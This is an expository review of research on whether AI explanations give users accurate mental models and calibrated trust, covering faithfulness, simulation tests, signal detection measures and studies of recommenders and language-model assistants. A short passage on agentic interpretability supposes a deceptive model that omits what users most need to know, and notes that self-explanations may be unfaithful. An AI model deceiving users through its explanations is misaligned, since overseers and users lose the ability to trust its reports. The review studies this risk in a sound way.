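# Whether explanations give users a correct mental model of an AI system and lasting trust in it

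## Mental models, trust and reliance, and how each is measured

Many AI systems give a reason along with an answer. A program that reads medical scans may highlight the part of the image that most influenced its result, and a chatbot may add a paragraph supporting its answer or show the steps it wrote out before answering. Explainable AI, the branch of computer science that develops such aids, grew up around systems that even their builders cannot easily understand. Its researchers have mostly hoped that explanations will help people understand a system better and know when to trust it. Whether explanations do this, and for how long, depends on people as much as on the systems, so much of the field's vocabulary comes from psychology and from older research on pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, who worked with automation long before chatbots existed.

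### The picture of the machine and the picture of the task

A mental model is a person's internal picture of how something works, which they use to predict what it will do. Norman (1983), in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, distinguished it from the system itself and from the accurate account of the system that a designer or teacher draws up, which should be complete and consistent. A user's mental model develops through use and is usually wrong in technical detail. It only has to work well enough, and the user must be able to "run" it mentally to predict what will happen next.

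Norman watched people do sums on pocket calculators while thinking aloud. One type of calculator needed two presses of the CLEAR key to empty all its registers, and the other two types needed no clearing between problems. People pressed CLEAR several times on all of them. One woman would not use the memory at all for fear of wiping it. These habits made sense, because a single over-cautious rule that works on every machine takes a few extra keystrokes but spares the user from remembering which machine is which.

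Norman observed from such sessions that mental models are incomplete, that people can run them only within narrow limits, and that people forget the details of systems they don't use. Users also keep habits they themselves call superstitions, willingly do extra physical work to save mental effort, and mix up similar devices. Someone who switches between three chatbots with near-identical screens is in much the same position. Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they build their own model of it from what people do and say, and that model may be wrong.

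Someone who works with an AI system has at least two mental models, one of the system and one of the task. Suppose a loan officer reads that a system rejected an applicant because of a short time in their current job. The officer may conclude that the system gives weight to time in the job, which is a belief about the system, or that people in new jobs default more often, which is a belief about borrowers. An accurate explanation supports the first belief, but the second could still be false because the system may be wrong about who defaults.

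In *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, Holstein and Satzger (2025) make a finer distinction between three mental models, each of which they say develops from a different kind of information. The domain model is the user's understanding of the task and of what the data represent, and it develops from context about the data. The information-processing model is the user's understanding of how the AI system turns inputs into recommendations and when its output is reliable, and it develops from transparency about the system's reasoning. Complementarity awareness is the user's sense of when they know better than the system and when the system does better, and it develops from feedback on what the user and the system each got right.

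Their example is an engineer on a production line. The AI system flags an anomaly, and she can tell that it reacted to a sudden drop in temperature followed by a slow rise. She knows that this happens when somebody opens a window in winter, and that it doesn't harm the product. She also knows that she is better than the system at judging this sort of thing, so she overrides the alarm.

The framework is a set of hypotheses that Holstein and Satzger derive from theory and do not test. They grant that each mechanism can backfire, for instance when a simplified explanation misdescribes the system. The categories also overlap. They list feature importance, a score for how much each input counted, as a way of giving context about the data, but they list LIME and SHAP, two standard methods for computing such scores, as ways of making the system's reasoning transparent. The same bar chart can fit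 both categories. Which mental model it changes depends on what the reader thinks it describes, so researchers who want to know which one changed have to test for both.

A user's mental model can also describe when a system is reliable without describing how it works. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's model of reliability as a function, m: x → {T, F}, which marks each input x according to whether the user trusts the system to get it right. In the paper's example, a doctor uses a system that predicts, with 95% accuracy, which discharged patients will be readmitted to hospital. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients, though she may not know why. The developer then installs a new version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. Her mental model is now wrong about the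 patients for whom she relies on the system, although the system has become more accurate overall and nobody has told her anything false.

### Trust and reliance

People have used the word "trust" for a belief, an attitude, a willingness and an act. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review on which much later work builds, defines it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, such as following a system's advice or leaving the autopilot on. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often do not. An operator may trust a system but leave it off because engaging it takes too long. Workload and self-confidence can also cause people to rely on a system more or less than they trust it.

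Trust and reliance can each be too high or too low. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's capabilities, "distrust" for trust that falls short of them, and "calibration" for the match between trust and capabilities. The behavioural counterpart of overtrust is overreliance, which means following the system when it is wrong.

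Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A user who correctly expects a system to be right 60% of the time, and trusts every answer to that degree, is perfectly calibrated on average but cannot tell which answers are more reliable. Lee and See therefore add resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. Trust that is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not requires calibration, resolution and specificity.

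Studies don't always follow these definitions. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found that the field has no single definition of appropriate trust and that researchers often confuse it with appropriate reliance. One of the first studies of trust calibration, from 1994, defined it as the relation between a system's reliability and the user's reliance, which is a behaviour, rather than the user's trust, which is an attitude. It therefore helps to check what participants did in any study with "trust" in its title.

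Lee and See name performance, process and purpose as the three bases of trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does now and has done in the past. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. Users learn about performance from a tally of right and wrong answers, and mostly about process from an explanation of a single answer. They also infer one basis from another, so a method that looks sensible can raise their confidence in a record that nobody has checked. According to Lee and See, trust with a single basis tends to be fragile, while trust with several can be quite robust.

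### What users get as a reason

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ask language models yes/no questions that require unstated knowledge. A common example of this type of question is whether Aristotle used a laptop. An AI system that answers "no" could justify that answer in several ways.

An explanation could highlight the words in the question that most affected the answer, presumably "Aristotle" and "laptop". Software can find these words by deleting each word in turn and measuring how much the output changes, or by fitting a simple model to the system's behaviour on similar inputs. For images, the equivalent is a heatmap. Highlights are compact, but they don't show how the parts work together. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example in which the highlighted words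 might be "Rodney", "California" and "USA". The highlights don't show that the match between "Rodney" in the claim and "Rodney" in the evidence played a part.

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. Asked whether Aristotle used a laptop, a model might write that Aristotle died in 322 BC and laptops date from the twentieth century, so the answer is no. Most users of commercial chatbots see only a summary of the trace, such as "compared the philosopher's lifetime with the history of portable computers". Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show summaries and withhold the trace itself.

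A post-hoc explanation justifies an answer after it has been given. If the question is whether Aristotle used a laptop, the explanation might be "No, because there were no computers in ancient Greece." This reasoning may have played no part in producing the answer, and it may even come from a different model. Palod and colleagues used DeepSeek R1 to answer the questions and DeepSeek V3 to write the justifications. They also tried a dual explanation, which gives arguments for and against the answer, though the argument against would be weak in the Aristotle example.

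All of these can be true facts about the world and still misdescribe how the system reached its answer. The model may have answered "no" without using dates at all, because questions that pair an ancient name with a modern gadget nearly always have that answer. Faithfulness, which some researchers call correctness, is how far an explanation reflects what drove the model's answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation is an approximation and loses something.

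Jacovi and Goldberg use a thought experiment to show why faithfulness needs its own test. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users find the content words more convincing, so they follow the system more when it is right and make better decisions, even though the highlights always misdescribe the system. Sun accordingly treats utility, which is whether an explanation helps people do what they are trying to do, as a third quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility.

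Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue more hopefully, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, that a faithful explanation helps an observer understand a model well enough to predict its answers on related inputs. For example, if a model assesses two patients for heart disease who differ only in age and gives different answers, age made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. They score explanations by "normalised simulatability gain", the share of the possible improvement in prediction that an explanation delivers. The link between faithfulness and prediction is weaker when the observer is a person, because a perfectly faithful explanation may be too long or too technical to use.

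### Measuring understanding

The simplest way to measure understanding and trust is to ask people to rate their own. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had participants rate their understanding, the clarity of what they saw and their trust, each on a scale from 1 to 5. This is a reasonable way to measure trust, since people can report their own attitudes, though we can't tell whether an average of 4 out of 5 is good or bad without knowing how reliable the system is. Ratings are a poor measure of understanding because people with a wrong mental model of a system usually don't know it is wrong, so the ratings capture only perceived understanding.

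In a simulation test, people show what they know about a model by predicting its output. In forward simulation, they predict the output on a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input with the model's answer, then predict its answer to a changed version. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) set out what a fair test requires. Their forward test has four stages. Users study 16 examples with the model's outputs, predict its output on 16 or 32 new inputs, study the original examples again with explanations, and then predict again. Any rise in accuracy between the two rounds of predictions is the estimated effect of the explanations.

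The controls matter more than they may seem to.

- Users make predictions about inputs whose explanations they have not seen, because many explanations give the output away. A LIME display, for instance, includes the predicted probability.
- Users first work from the same examples without explanations, so that the explanations get no credit for what the bare examples taught.
- The test contains a balanced mix of cases where the model is right and where it is wrong. Otherwise anyone who knows the subject could score well by giving the true answer.
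- Users must answer every item, since a method that is clear on a few cases and useless on the rest would otherwise look better than it is.

The before-and-after design still has a weakness, because by the second round users have seen the examples twice, whether or not they were given explanations.

Hong and Roth ran the counterfactual version with people. Participants read a question, a "robot's" answer and a follow-up question, first without the robot's explanation and later with it. For example, the original question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the follow-up whether it could outrun a *sports* car. Participants were told to predict the robot's answer to the follow-up and set aside their own opinion. They guessed, rated their confidence and wrote a line explaining their reasoning.

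The result of such a test depends heavily on the follow-up questions. Mayne and colleagues relay an example in which a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because a hummingbird weighs two grams and a pea weighs one. The follow-up question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. To predict the model's answer, a person has to know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill, so a wrong prediction would hardly show that the explanation was poor. A larger gap is that a person may predict that a system will answer "yes" without knowing whether "yes" is right.

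### Measuring reliance

For decisions, the crudest measure is how often people accept the system's answers. It is almost uninformative, because a rise may come from accepting more right answers, more wrong ones or both. Cohen and colleagues therefore separate the two cases. Agreement with correct predictions is the share of the AI's right answers that a participant adopts. Error recovery is the share of its wrong answers that the participant rejects and replaces with the correct one. A third measure, agreement with wrong advice, measures overreliance directly.

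Agreement overstates influence, since a person who agrees with the AI might have reached the same answer alone. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) therefore assume that people who already agree keep their answer, so that only disagreements reveal how they handle advice. Error recovery has a different drawback, because it measures both whether people notice an error and whether they can solve the problem themselves. To avoid this, Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that they could follow but mostly not solve, and asked only whether the AI's answer was right. The graduates then had to base their judgment almost entirely on the explanation. This isolates the explanation's influence very well, but it is less representative of uses where people usually have relevant knowledge, such as a doctor reading a scan.

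Palod and colleagues also define false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a user judged right. They acknowledge that this measure has a loophole, because someone who judges every answer to be wrong never shows false trust.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A user accepts or rejects each answer, once without explanations and once with them. A judgement is correct if the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

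| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 60 | 36 | 51 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 40 | 20 | 31 |
| All answers accepted | 56 | 82 |
| Correct judgements | 56 | 60 |
| d′ | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Acceptance has risen sharply, and correct judgements have risen from 56 to 60. It would be true to report that explanations raised both trust and accuracy, but a user who accepted all 100 answers without reading them would also have made 60 correct judgements.

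These totals combine two things: how well users tell right answers from wrong ones, and how readily they accept answers in general. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that Berger and colleagues apply to AI advice, measures them separately. Suppose each answer looks more or less right to the user. Right answers look better on average, but the impressions vary, forming two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for right answers and one for wrong. The user accepts any answer that looks better than some threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It measures the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and is zero for someone who is guessing. The position of the threshold, called response bias or the criterion, measures how readily the user accepts answers.

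To compute d′, take the hit rate H, the share of right answers accepted, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of wrong answers accepted. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, and

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F).

Without explanations, H is 36/60 = 0.60 and F is 20/40 = 0.50, so d′ = 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. With them, H is 0.85 and F is 0.775, so d′ = 1.04 − 0.76 = 0.28. The criterion, c = −½[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)], changes much more, from −0.13 to −0.90, and a negative value means the user leans towards accepting answers. If the explanations had only lowered the user's threshold for acceptance, 51 accepted right answers would have come with about 31.3 accepted wrong ones, which is close to the 31 the user accepted. A user who accepted 51 right answers but only 20 wrong ones would have a d′ of 1.04 and 71 correct judgements.

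Whether a lower threshold is bad depends on how harmful the mistakes are. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies the same theory to people who check AI-assisted work, describes overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes. It bases the best threshold on how often errors occur and how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the example, the explanations add 11 wrong acceptances and remove 15 wrong rejections. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the explanations leave the user slightly better off. If a wrong acceptance is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as a wrong rejection, they leave the user worse off.

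The measure assumes those equal-width curves and needs a fair number of answers. Palod and colleagues gave each participant eight problems, four with wrong AI answers. A participant who accepts all four wrong answers has a false-alarm rate of 1, and Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the count and one to the total, which turns four out of four into 4.5/5, or 0.9. With so few items per person, a small difference in d′ can easily be noise.

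The case for explanations depends on three linked steps. First, an explanation should help users understand the system, which we can test by checking whether they predict its behavior better on inputs they have not seen. Second, that understanding should lead to deserved trust, which we can test by looking for a higher d′, since a higher acceptance rate is not enough to show it. Third, that trust should last through weeks of use, after the explanations stop, and after an update like the one in the doctor example.

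## The view that explanations teach users how a model works

Someone who knows how a machine works usually copes better when it does something unexpected. Psychologists distinguish a functional mental model, which covers how to use a machine, from a structural one, which covers how and why it works. A functional model of a computer is enough for writing letters on it, but doesn't help when the computer won't switch on. People who believe explanations teach users how AI systems work want users to have structural models and see explanations as the way to provide them.

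A music program might recommend artists whom people describe in similar words. A listener who knows this can predict that the program will sometimes group two artists who sound nothing alike, because reviewers use the same labels for both. They also know to correct this by giving the program a more distinctive word. If they continue to trust the recommendations, they do so having thought about the program's method. A record of past hits and misses would be little help in judging its recommendations for a kind of music they had never asked for.

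Research on older machines supports this view. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites a report on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understood its logic were better at overriding it when it behaved unsafely than drivers who only knew how to operate it.

### Fifteen minutes of teaching

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, tested the view on AuPair, an internet radio service they built for the purpose. A user started a station by naming an artist, and AuPair searched a library of more than 36,000 songs for music by similar artists. The user could then correct the station by rating songs, saying a song was too mellow, telling the station to prefer or avoid a description such as "garage rock", or ruling out a whole decade.

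All 62 participants, only one of whom knew any computer science, had a 15-minute lesson in using the controls. Thirty, chosen at random, had another 15 minutes on how AuPair worked. They learned how it compared artists by the words people used to describe them, where it got those words, and which features it took from the audio files. Everyone then used AuPair on their own and came back on the fifth day.

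Participants took the same test on the first and last days. Each of its six questions described a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Each answer scored +1 if right or −1 if wrong, and this was multiplied by the participant's confidence, rated from 1 to 4. Totals could range from −24 to +24.

The participants who had been taught how AuPair worked scored clearly higher on understanding it on the first day and were still ahead on the fifth. Neither group's average changed significantly in between, so the taught group retained what they had learned, and the untaught group did not catch up by using AuPair. Practice did make the untaught group more confident, raising their certainty that they understood AuPair from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, about level with the taught group's 5.3.

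It is less clear whether the lesson helped people correct AuPair. Only the listener can judge whether a station plays what they like, so Kulesza and colleagues had to rely on participants' opinions. The taught group was not significantly more satisfied with its playlists than the untaught group, and higher test scores did not predict satisfaction either. But people whose scores rose most between the two tests were more likely to say that adjusting the station had been worth the effort, and they spent less time adjusting it. They also tended to be happier with the music, though that result narrowly missed significance.

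These links are weak, with improvement accounting for only 7% of the variation in how worthwhile people found the effort. They are also correlations, and the random assignment supports only the finding that lessons improve mental models. People who were enjoying AuPair may have explored it more and so learned more. Kulesza and colleagues doubt this because people who made more adjustments improved more in the taught group (r = 0.39) but not in the untaught group (r = 0.01). But with about 30 people in each group, the difference between these correlations could easily be due to chance.

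The experiment is evidence against the worry that technical detail overwhelms ordinary users, because the taught participants reported no heavier mental load than the untaught ones. General confidence with computers rose in 22 of the 30 taught participants and 16 of the 32 untaught ones.

### Nothing but the truth, and the whole truth

AuPair's users had a human tutor, but most people get their explanations from a screen, and commercial recommenders often offer a single sentence. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) asked what a written explanation should contain, and distinguished soundness from completeness. Soundness ("nothing but the truth") is how accurately each part of an explanation describes the system, so replacing the system's real method with a simpler rule makes an explanation less sound. Completeness ("the whole truth") is how much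 of the system the explanation describes, so an accurate explanation that leaves out half of the method is less complete.

Their second recommender first searched 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose listening was most like the participant's, and took artists from those users' favourites. It then chose songs by combining predictions of whether the participant would like them from 100 decision trees, each a series of questions about features such as loudness and tempo. Seventeen participants listened to up to eight recommendations each and read paper sheets that explained them. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the program had picked it.

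| Group | Account of how songs were chosen | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Sample of the real trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium on both | One simplified tree | 10 | No |
| Sound but incomplete | Sample of the real trees | 5 | No |
| Complete but unsound | A tree with a single feature | 15 | Yes |

The researchers scored each participant from 0 to 10, based on the number of right statements about the program minus wrong ones. The group with sound and complete sheets had three of the four highest scores. In the final questionnaire, only members of that group correctly described how the program chose songs. Most people who read the medium sheets scored near the bottom, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected those sheets to be the best compromise.

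Considered separately, completeness helped participants more than soundness did. More participants understood how the program found artists as completeness rose, but fewer did as soundness rose. People given accurate sheets on how the program chose songs studied them closely, looked at the overview only about half as often as people given the least accurate sheets, and ended up with more unanswered questions.

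Oversimplifying also had a drawback, since the three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations came from the group with unsound sheets. One member of that group couldn't see why the program kept going back to loudness. The suspicion was justified, but participants had no way to check it and seem to have judged the explanations by whether they sounded reasonable. The same group rated its sheets as slightly more sound than complete, although they were actually more complete than sound.

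With seventeen people in four groups, the study can only suggest a pattern. Much of the benefit credited to completeness may also have come from the overview, since half of the participants who referred to it described the process correctly, a larger share than for any other sheet. Complete sheets did not prevent mistakes. The best score was 8.4, and every participant at some point thought the program had information that it lacked, such as the singer's tone of voice, although they all had a full list of its inputs.

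### Why recommenders were easy to teach

Both recommenders were unusually favourable cases for the view. Their methods could be explained on a few sheets of paper or in a quarter of an hour. AuPair's users could also act on what they had learned. A user who knew that it compared artists by descriptive words could type "Merseybeat" where a less informed user would type "oldies", and then hear whether the music got better. People seldom study explanations they can't use. Kulesza and colleagues mention work by Bunt and colleagues in which users with no direct control over a system's reasoning took very little interest in explanations of it.

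An obvious objection is that large language models have few of these advantages. Nobody can fit a sound and complete account of one on a few sheets of paper. Rismani and colleagues add that developers keep updating and retraining these models, so it is hard to say what a correct mental model of one would contain. People also use them for almost anything, and a lesson that helps with one task may be useless for another.

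Rismani and colleagues tested whether a structural mental model changes what people do with a language model. Their 48 participants, who had little experience of AI writing tools, had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for an invented customer-service job. They could press the Tab key to see five continuations suggested by an older OpenAI model, and type instructions such as "use positive language" in a separate box. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the model generates suggestions, how the program filters them, and how the user's text and instructions affect them. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

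The researchers expected people who watched the longer video to steer the assistant more, accept fewer faulty suggestions and write letters with fewer errors. In an earlier pilot with eight people, 11% of the suggestions accepted by the better-informed participants contained mistakes, compared with 22% for the others.

The main study found the opposite. A short quiz confirmed that the longer video taught people more about how the assistant worked, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, accepted them, edited them or gave instructions. The better-informed group accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters. Their finished letters also contained more errors, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, according to Grammarly, a commercial grammar checker. The researchers rated the two groups' letters about equally for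 relevance, flow and tone. The better-informed group found the assistant easier to use, but that difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the five ratings the researchers compared.

Rismani and colleagues cautiously suggest overtrust as one possible explanation, since hearing how the assistant worked may have made it seem more competent than it was. The better-informed participants may instead have paid more attention to what a suggestion said than to how it was spelled. Language may also have mattered, as only 42% of them were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. A check found no sign that this difference explained the faulty suggestions they accepted, but a sample of 48 people is too small to rule it out.

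Another possible reason, more favourable to the view that explanations teach, is that understanding helps only with the failures it is relevant to. The longer video covered how the assistant produces its suggestions, which does not help people spot a misspelled word, whereas AuPair's lesson covered the controls that people went on to use. If this is right, a lesson on where a language model tends to go wrong might have worked better than one on how it generates text, but the video study did not include such a lesson.

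### Letting the model do the teaching

Language models also have an advantage over recommenders because they can answer questions. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose a research programme based on this ability. They use the term "agentic interpretability" for any method in which a language model takes the initiative in helping a person understand it, over many turns of conversation, by forming a picture of what that person knows. They compare the model to a teacher whose success depends on what the student understands. The paper gives hypothetical examples but reports no experiments.

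Suppose a user wants to know what a model counts as a good answer. The model infers from the conversation what the user already knows and where they are confused, then gives an explanation at that level, perhaps that it favours flowery language. It also clarifies points and suggests things to explore without being asked. It judges from the user's replies what they have understood and adjusts its approach, and it can set quizzes to find the remaining gaps. Without an understanding of the user, the model would have to guess what they needed or give them too much detail. Teaching that responds to confusion in this way could have helped the readers who got stuck on Kulesza and colleagues' sheets of decision trees.

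Kim and colleagues also describe how to test what the user has learned. A function f assigns each pair of an input x and an output y a property c = f(x, y), which in the example is whether the model would judge y a good answer to x. After the conversation, the user sees new pairs and judges c for themselves, giving ĉ. The more often ĉ matches c, the better the user understands the model's idea of a good answer. This is forward simulation applied to a single concept. The concept may be one that no human has yet, such as the chess ideas that researchers have extracted from the program AlphaZero.

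When a user wants to change the model, the test is whether the conversation leads to a new version whose outputs have more of the property the user wants, without the model changing much in other ways. AuPair's users had a similar aim. Kim and colleagues admit that this test may only measure improvement in the model, which developers could achieve without anyone understanding the model better.

Kim and colleagues contrast their conversational approach with "inspective" methods, which look inside the model. Mechanistic interpretability, for example, looks for the internal circuits that carry out a particular computation. Inspective methods usually produce something that other people can examine and argue about, such as a diagram or a list of influential training examples, whereas a conversation is different for every user. They propose that the model write a summary at the end, like the minutes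 of a meeting, but two users may still get different summaries.

A conversation is also likely to leave things out. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach may sacrifice completeness, the quality that seemed to matter most in the 2013 experiment. They use the word more strictly, to mean an account that covers every case and not just every stage of the process. The concern is similar, though, because a user who asks only about tone will not learn about anything else.

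The loss is most serious if the model is deceptive, since it could leave out what the user most needs to know. Kim and colleagues concede that their approach may be unsuitable in that case, and that inspective methods may suit high-stakes safety work better. They argue that most current models are cooperative enough for the approach to be worth developing now. They also suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers question a model while they switch off or amplify parts of it, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with what the researchers could see happening inside it.

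Explanations are hard to evaluate even when the model is honest. Kim and colleagues describe the human as "entangled" in the loop, because the user's replies help shape the explanation. Two users of the same method get different explanations, so researchers can't easily repeat an experiment or vary one thing at a time. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models to play the user during development, which is cheap, but accept that the final test must involve real people. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) raises the same difficulty and warns that a model's fluent explanations of itself may be unfaithful.

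### Whether follow-up questions help

Several experiments have compared conversations with fixed explanations. In the most encouraging, *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023), 120 people saw heatmaps or highlighted regions for three image classifiers that gave the same answers, and chose which classifier they thought would be most accurate on new images. Half then chatted with a human expert whom they took to be an AI system, while the other half reread the material for 15 minutes. The chat raised the share of correct choices from 38% to 53% with highlights made by LIME, and from 82% to 92% with heatmaps made by Grad-CAM. Rereading made almost no difference. The chat also raised trust in the explanations.

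Most questions in those chats were about basics, such as what a deep learning model is or how the highlighting works. A good teacher can evidently clear up that kind of confusion. But the test measured whether people could read the explanations, and Zhang and colleagues had picked images for which the better classifier also had the more sensible explanation.

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing a mental model. Participants learned about a program that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One group clicked on questions from a menu and read the answers in a chat window, and the other got all the answers at once in a report. In a final test without explanations, the first group was significantly better at predicting the program's output, but the groups did not differ in how well they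 felt they understood it. The participants who improved most asked most often what would happen if a single attribute changed, yet they rated that kind of answer the least useful. The analysis covers only 107 of the 200 people recruited, because the rest rushed, failed attention checks or did not finish.

The results are less encouraging when a language model answers users' questions. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, gave 42 people a deliberately flawed program that predicts bicycle rentals, along with graphs of how each factor affected its predictions. Half could question an assistant built on an OpenAI model, and half could consult a fixed set of questions and answers. Everyone then took a test without either kind of help. The assistant's users answered 50% of the questions about the program correctly and found 34% of its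 weak spots, compared with 47% and 31% for the others. Neither difference was significant, nor was the difference in how well the two groups predicted rentals themselves.

The experiment may have missed an effect of the assistant, because the sample was small and many participants made little use of the help. But *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), a study of 306 people judging loan applications, also found only limited gains in understanding when a conversational interface replaced a dashboard. Both interfaces led to overreliance, more so when a language model powered the conversation.

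Choosing what to ask may matter more than being able to chat. In Mindlin and colleagues' study, people using a chat window with only fixed questions and answers did better than a group that had to read everything at once. In Kruschel and colleagues' experiment, both groups could look up what they wanted, and free conversation added no measurable benefit. If this reading is right, a well-organised help page could provide much of the benefit.

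In all four experiments, people were learning about a classifier or a prediction program, and whoever answered their questions had reliable facts about it. A language model that explains itself may have no such facts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models have little insight into why they do well on some tasks and badly on others, just as native speakers can't usually state the grammar rules they follow. They hope that a user and a model can work this out together, with the user asking what the model would do in hypothetical cases. The user can then try those cases, and what the user learns from the results would be true of the model even if its explanations were false.

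## The view that explanations persuade more than they inform

Most people read an AI system's explanation, find that it makes sense, and carry on without testing it on further cases. According to a second view, this can mislead them, because an explanation can change how they feel about an answer without helping them judge whether it is correct.

On this view, explanations persuade for two reasons. First, people take fluency as a sign of competence, since someone who gives clear reasons usually knows the subject. They judge programs the same way, although a program may be able to write clear reasons for any answer, including a wrong one. Second, people can't easily check whether they understand something, so they rely on the feeling of understanding, which a clear explanation produces whether or not it is accurate.

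If this view is right, explanations should make people more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones. In signal detection theory, this means they should lower the threshold for accepting an answer without much changing d′, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People should also rate their understanding and trust higher, even if they would do no better on a test.

### The feeling of understanding

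People overrate their understanding of things much simpler than AI systems. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out step by step how the devices work. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker for facts such as the names of capital cities. Someone who tries to recall a capital finds out at once whether they know it, but people seldom have to explain how a zip works, so they seldom discover that they can't.

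In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in users of AI explanations. The participants, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online, had no technical background. They had to work out how a model behaved in general from SHAP feature scores for single predictions. Their ratings of their own understanding fell after the researchers tested them. The drop shows that the explanations of single predictions had led them to overestimate how well they understood the whole model, but they may still have learned something.

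Felt understanding matters more if trust depends on it, and there is recent evidence that it does. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts and images of the kind that data scientists use to explain a model, including a heatmap of a circuit board and a plot of what drives demand for rental bikes. Everyone saw all seven twice, once without any text and once with an OpenAI model's description of how to read the picture and what it meant. Each time, they rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model being explained works and one about trusting its prediction.

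With the text, average felt understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Truss and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the extra trust went along with the extra understanding. Of a total gain in trust of about 0.26 points, 0.24 went along with higher felt understanding, and the remaining 0.02 was indistinguishable from zero. An earlier sample of 63 people, who read texts by an older model, showed a similar split.

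The experiment's results fit the persuasion view well, but they would look the same if the texts had taught people something. Truss and colleagues never tested what participants knew, and they accept that the text may have improved understanding or may have created an illusion of it. The mediation result is also weaker than it seems. Participants rated their felt understanding and their trust for the same picture, so anything that made them feel better about it could have raised both ratings, and nobody varied felt understanding separately to see whether trust changed with it.

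Some of the extra trust may have been deserved. The model was instructed to mention accuracy improvements where it had figures for them, and according to the circuit board text, such heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. A reader who trusts the system more after learning this is responding to its record. The circuit board was one of the two scenarios where trust rose most. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, a difference that could be due to chance. Either they skimmed the text, or it saved them about as much time interpreting the picture as it took to read.

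### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Ratings can't settle whether explanations persuade or inform, so evidence about which advice people accept is more important. Several early experiments found that people make better decisions when an AI system explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that these gains had appeared only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best human-AI team. When the AI is that much better, anything that makes people defer to it will raise their accuracy, even an uninformative explanation.

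Bansal and colleagues used three datasets on which the AI was about as accurate as their participants. People with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Explanations didn't add to this improvement, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

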